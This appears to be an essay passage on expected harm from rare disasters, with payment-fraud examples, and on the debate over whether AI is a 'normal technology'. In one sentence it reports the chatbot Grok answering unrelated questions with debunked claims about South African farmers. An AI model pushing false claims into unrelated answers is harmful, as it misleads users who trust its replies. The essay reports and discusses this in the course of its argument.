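A technology can have a high chance of success and still have a large expected harm, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up. If 99 out of 100 technologies cause $1 billion of damage each and one causes $1 trillion, the average damage is about $11 billion, and the single disaster accounts for 91% of the total. Someone who studies 20 of the 100 at random has an 80% chance of missing the disaster. They would then report average damage of $1 billion, about one-eleventh of the true figure, even if they made no mistakes.

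This problem remains even if all 98 past cases went well, because Laplace's rule still gives a 1% chance that the next one fails. If a success means $1 billion of damage and a failure means $1 trillion, the expected damage is again about $11 billion, nearly all of it from an outcome that has never happened. So even if people usually manage such risks, that is a bad reason to ignore this one.

The theft from Binance showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, since it alone nearly doubled North Korea's recorded total. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution against an unlikely disaster if people can invent the size of the loss. Odlyzko's demand that people compare dangers before paying for protection is a fair answer to such claims. A warning about a rare disaster deserves more weight when someone can explain step by step how it would happen and which safeguards would fail to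 stop it.

Credit limits, cancelled card numbers and reversed charges cap the largest possible loss on cards. An exchange that holds billions in a currency whose transfers nobody can reverse could lose its entire balance. Even so, the two systems could have similar average losses for years.

### The same argument about artificial intelligence

Writers on AI have had a version of this dispute since 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the Internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but object to treating it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence.

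In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their view is an account of how AI and society affect each other. They reject the common reading of it as a claim that AI belongs in the class of ordinary technologies and will therefore turn out like them, and say they are not sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". If that account is the core of their view, critics have to dispute it, and pointing out that AI is new in some respect is not enough.

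Their critics doubt that the account will continue to hold. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the disagreement depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work and left other kinds to people. A machine that could do everything better, including managing other machines, would have no precedent, so past technologies would be the wrong comparison. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the comparison is popular mainly because people want it to be true. A more sympathetic writer in Prospect worries that calling AI "normal" implies that people already understand how it behaves. He points to a day in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with debunked claims about the murder of white farmers in South Africa.

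By contrast, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". He and theahura could both be right, since Vinsel describes how people use today's systems and theahura describes what later systems may be able to do. Ordinary adoption is also weak evidence about extreme risks, because asbestos and online shopping both spread in ordinary ways, yet asbestos did far more harm.

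The history of online payment is a fair precedent for only some of the harms in this dispute. It applies to AI-written phishing messages that steal card numbers, because banks would see the losses within weeks and could reverse most of the charges. It is a poor precedent for failures that nobody notices in time or that nobody can undo, which worry the critics most.
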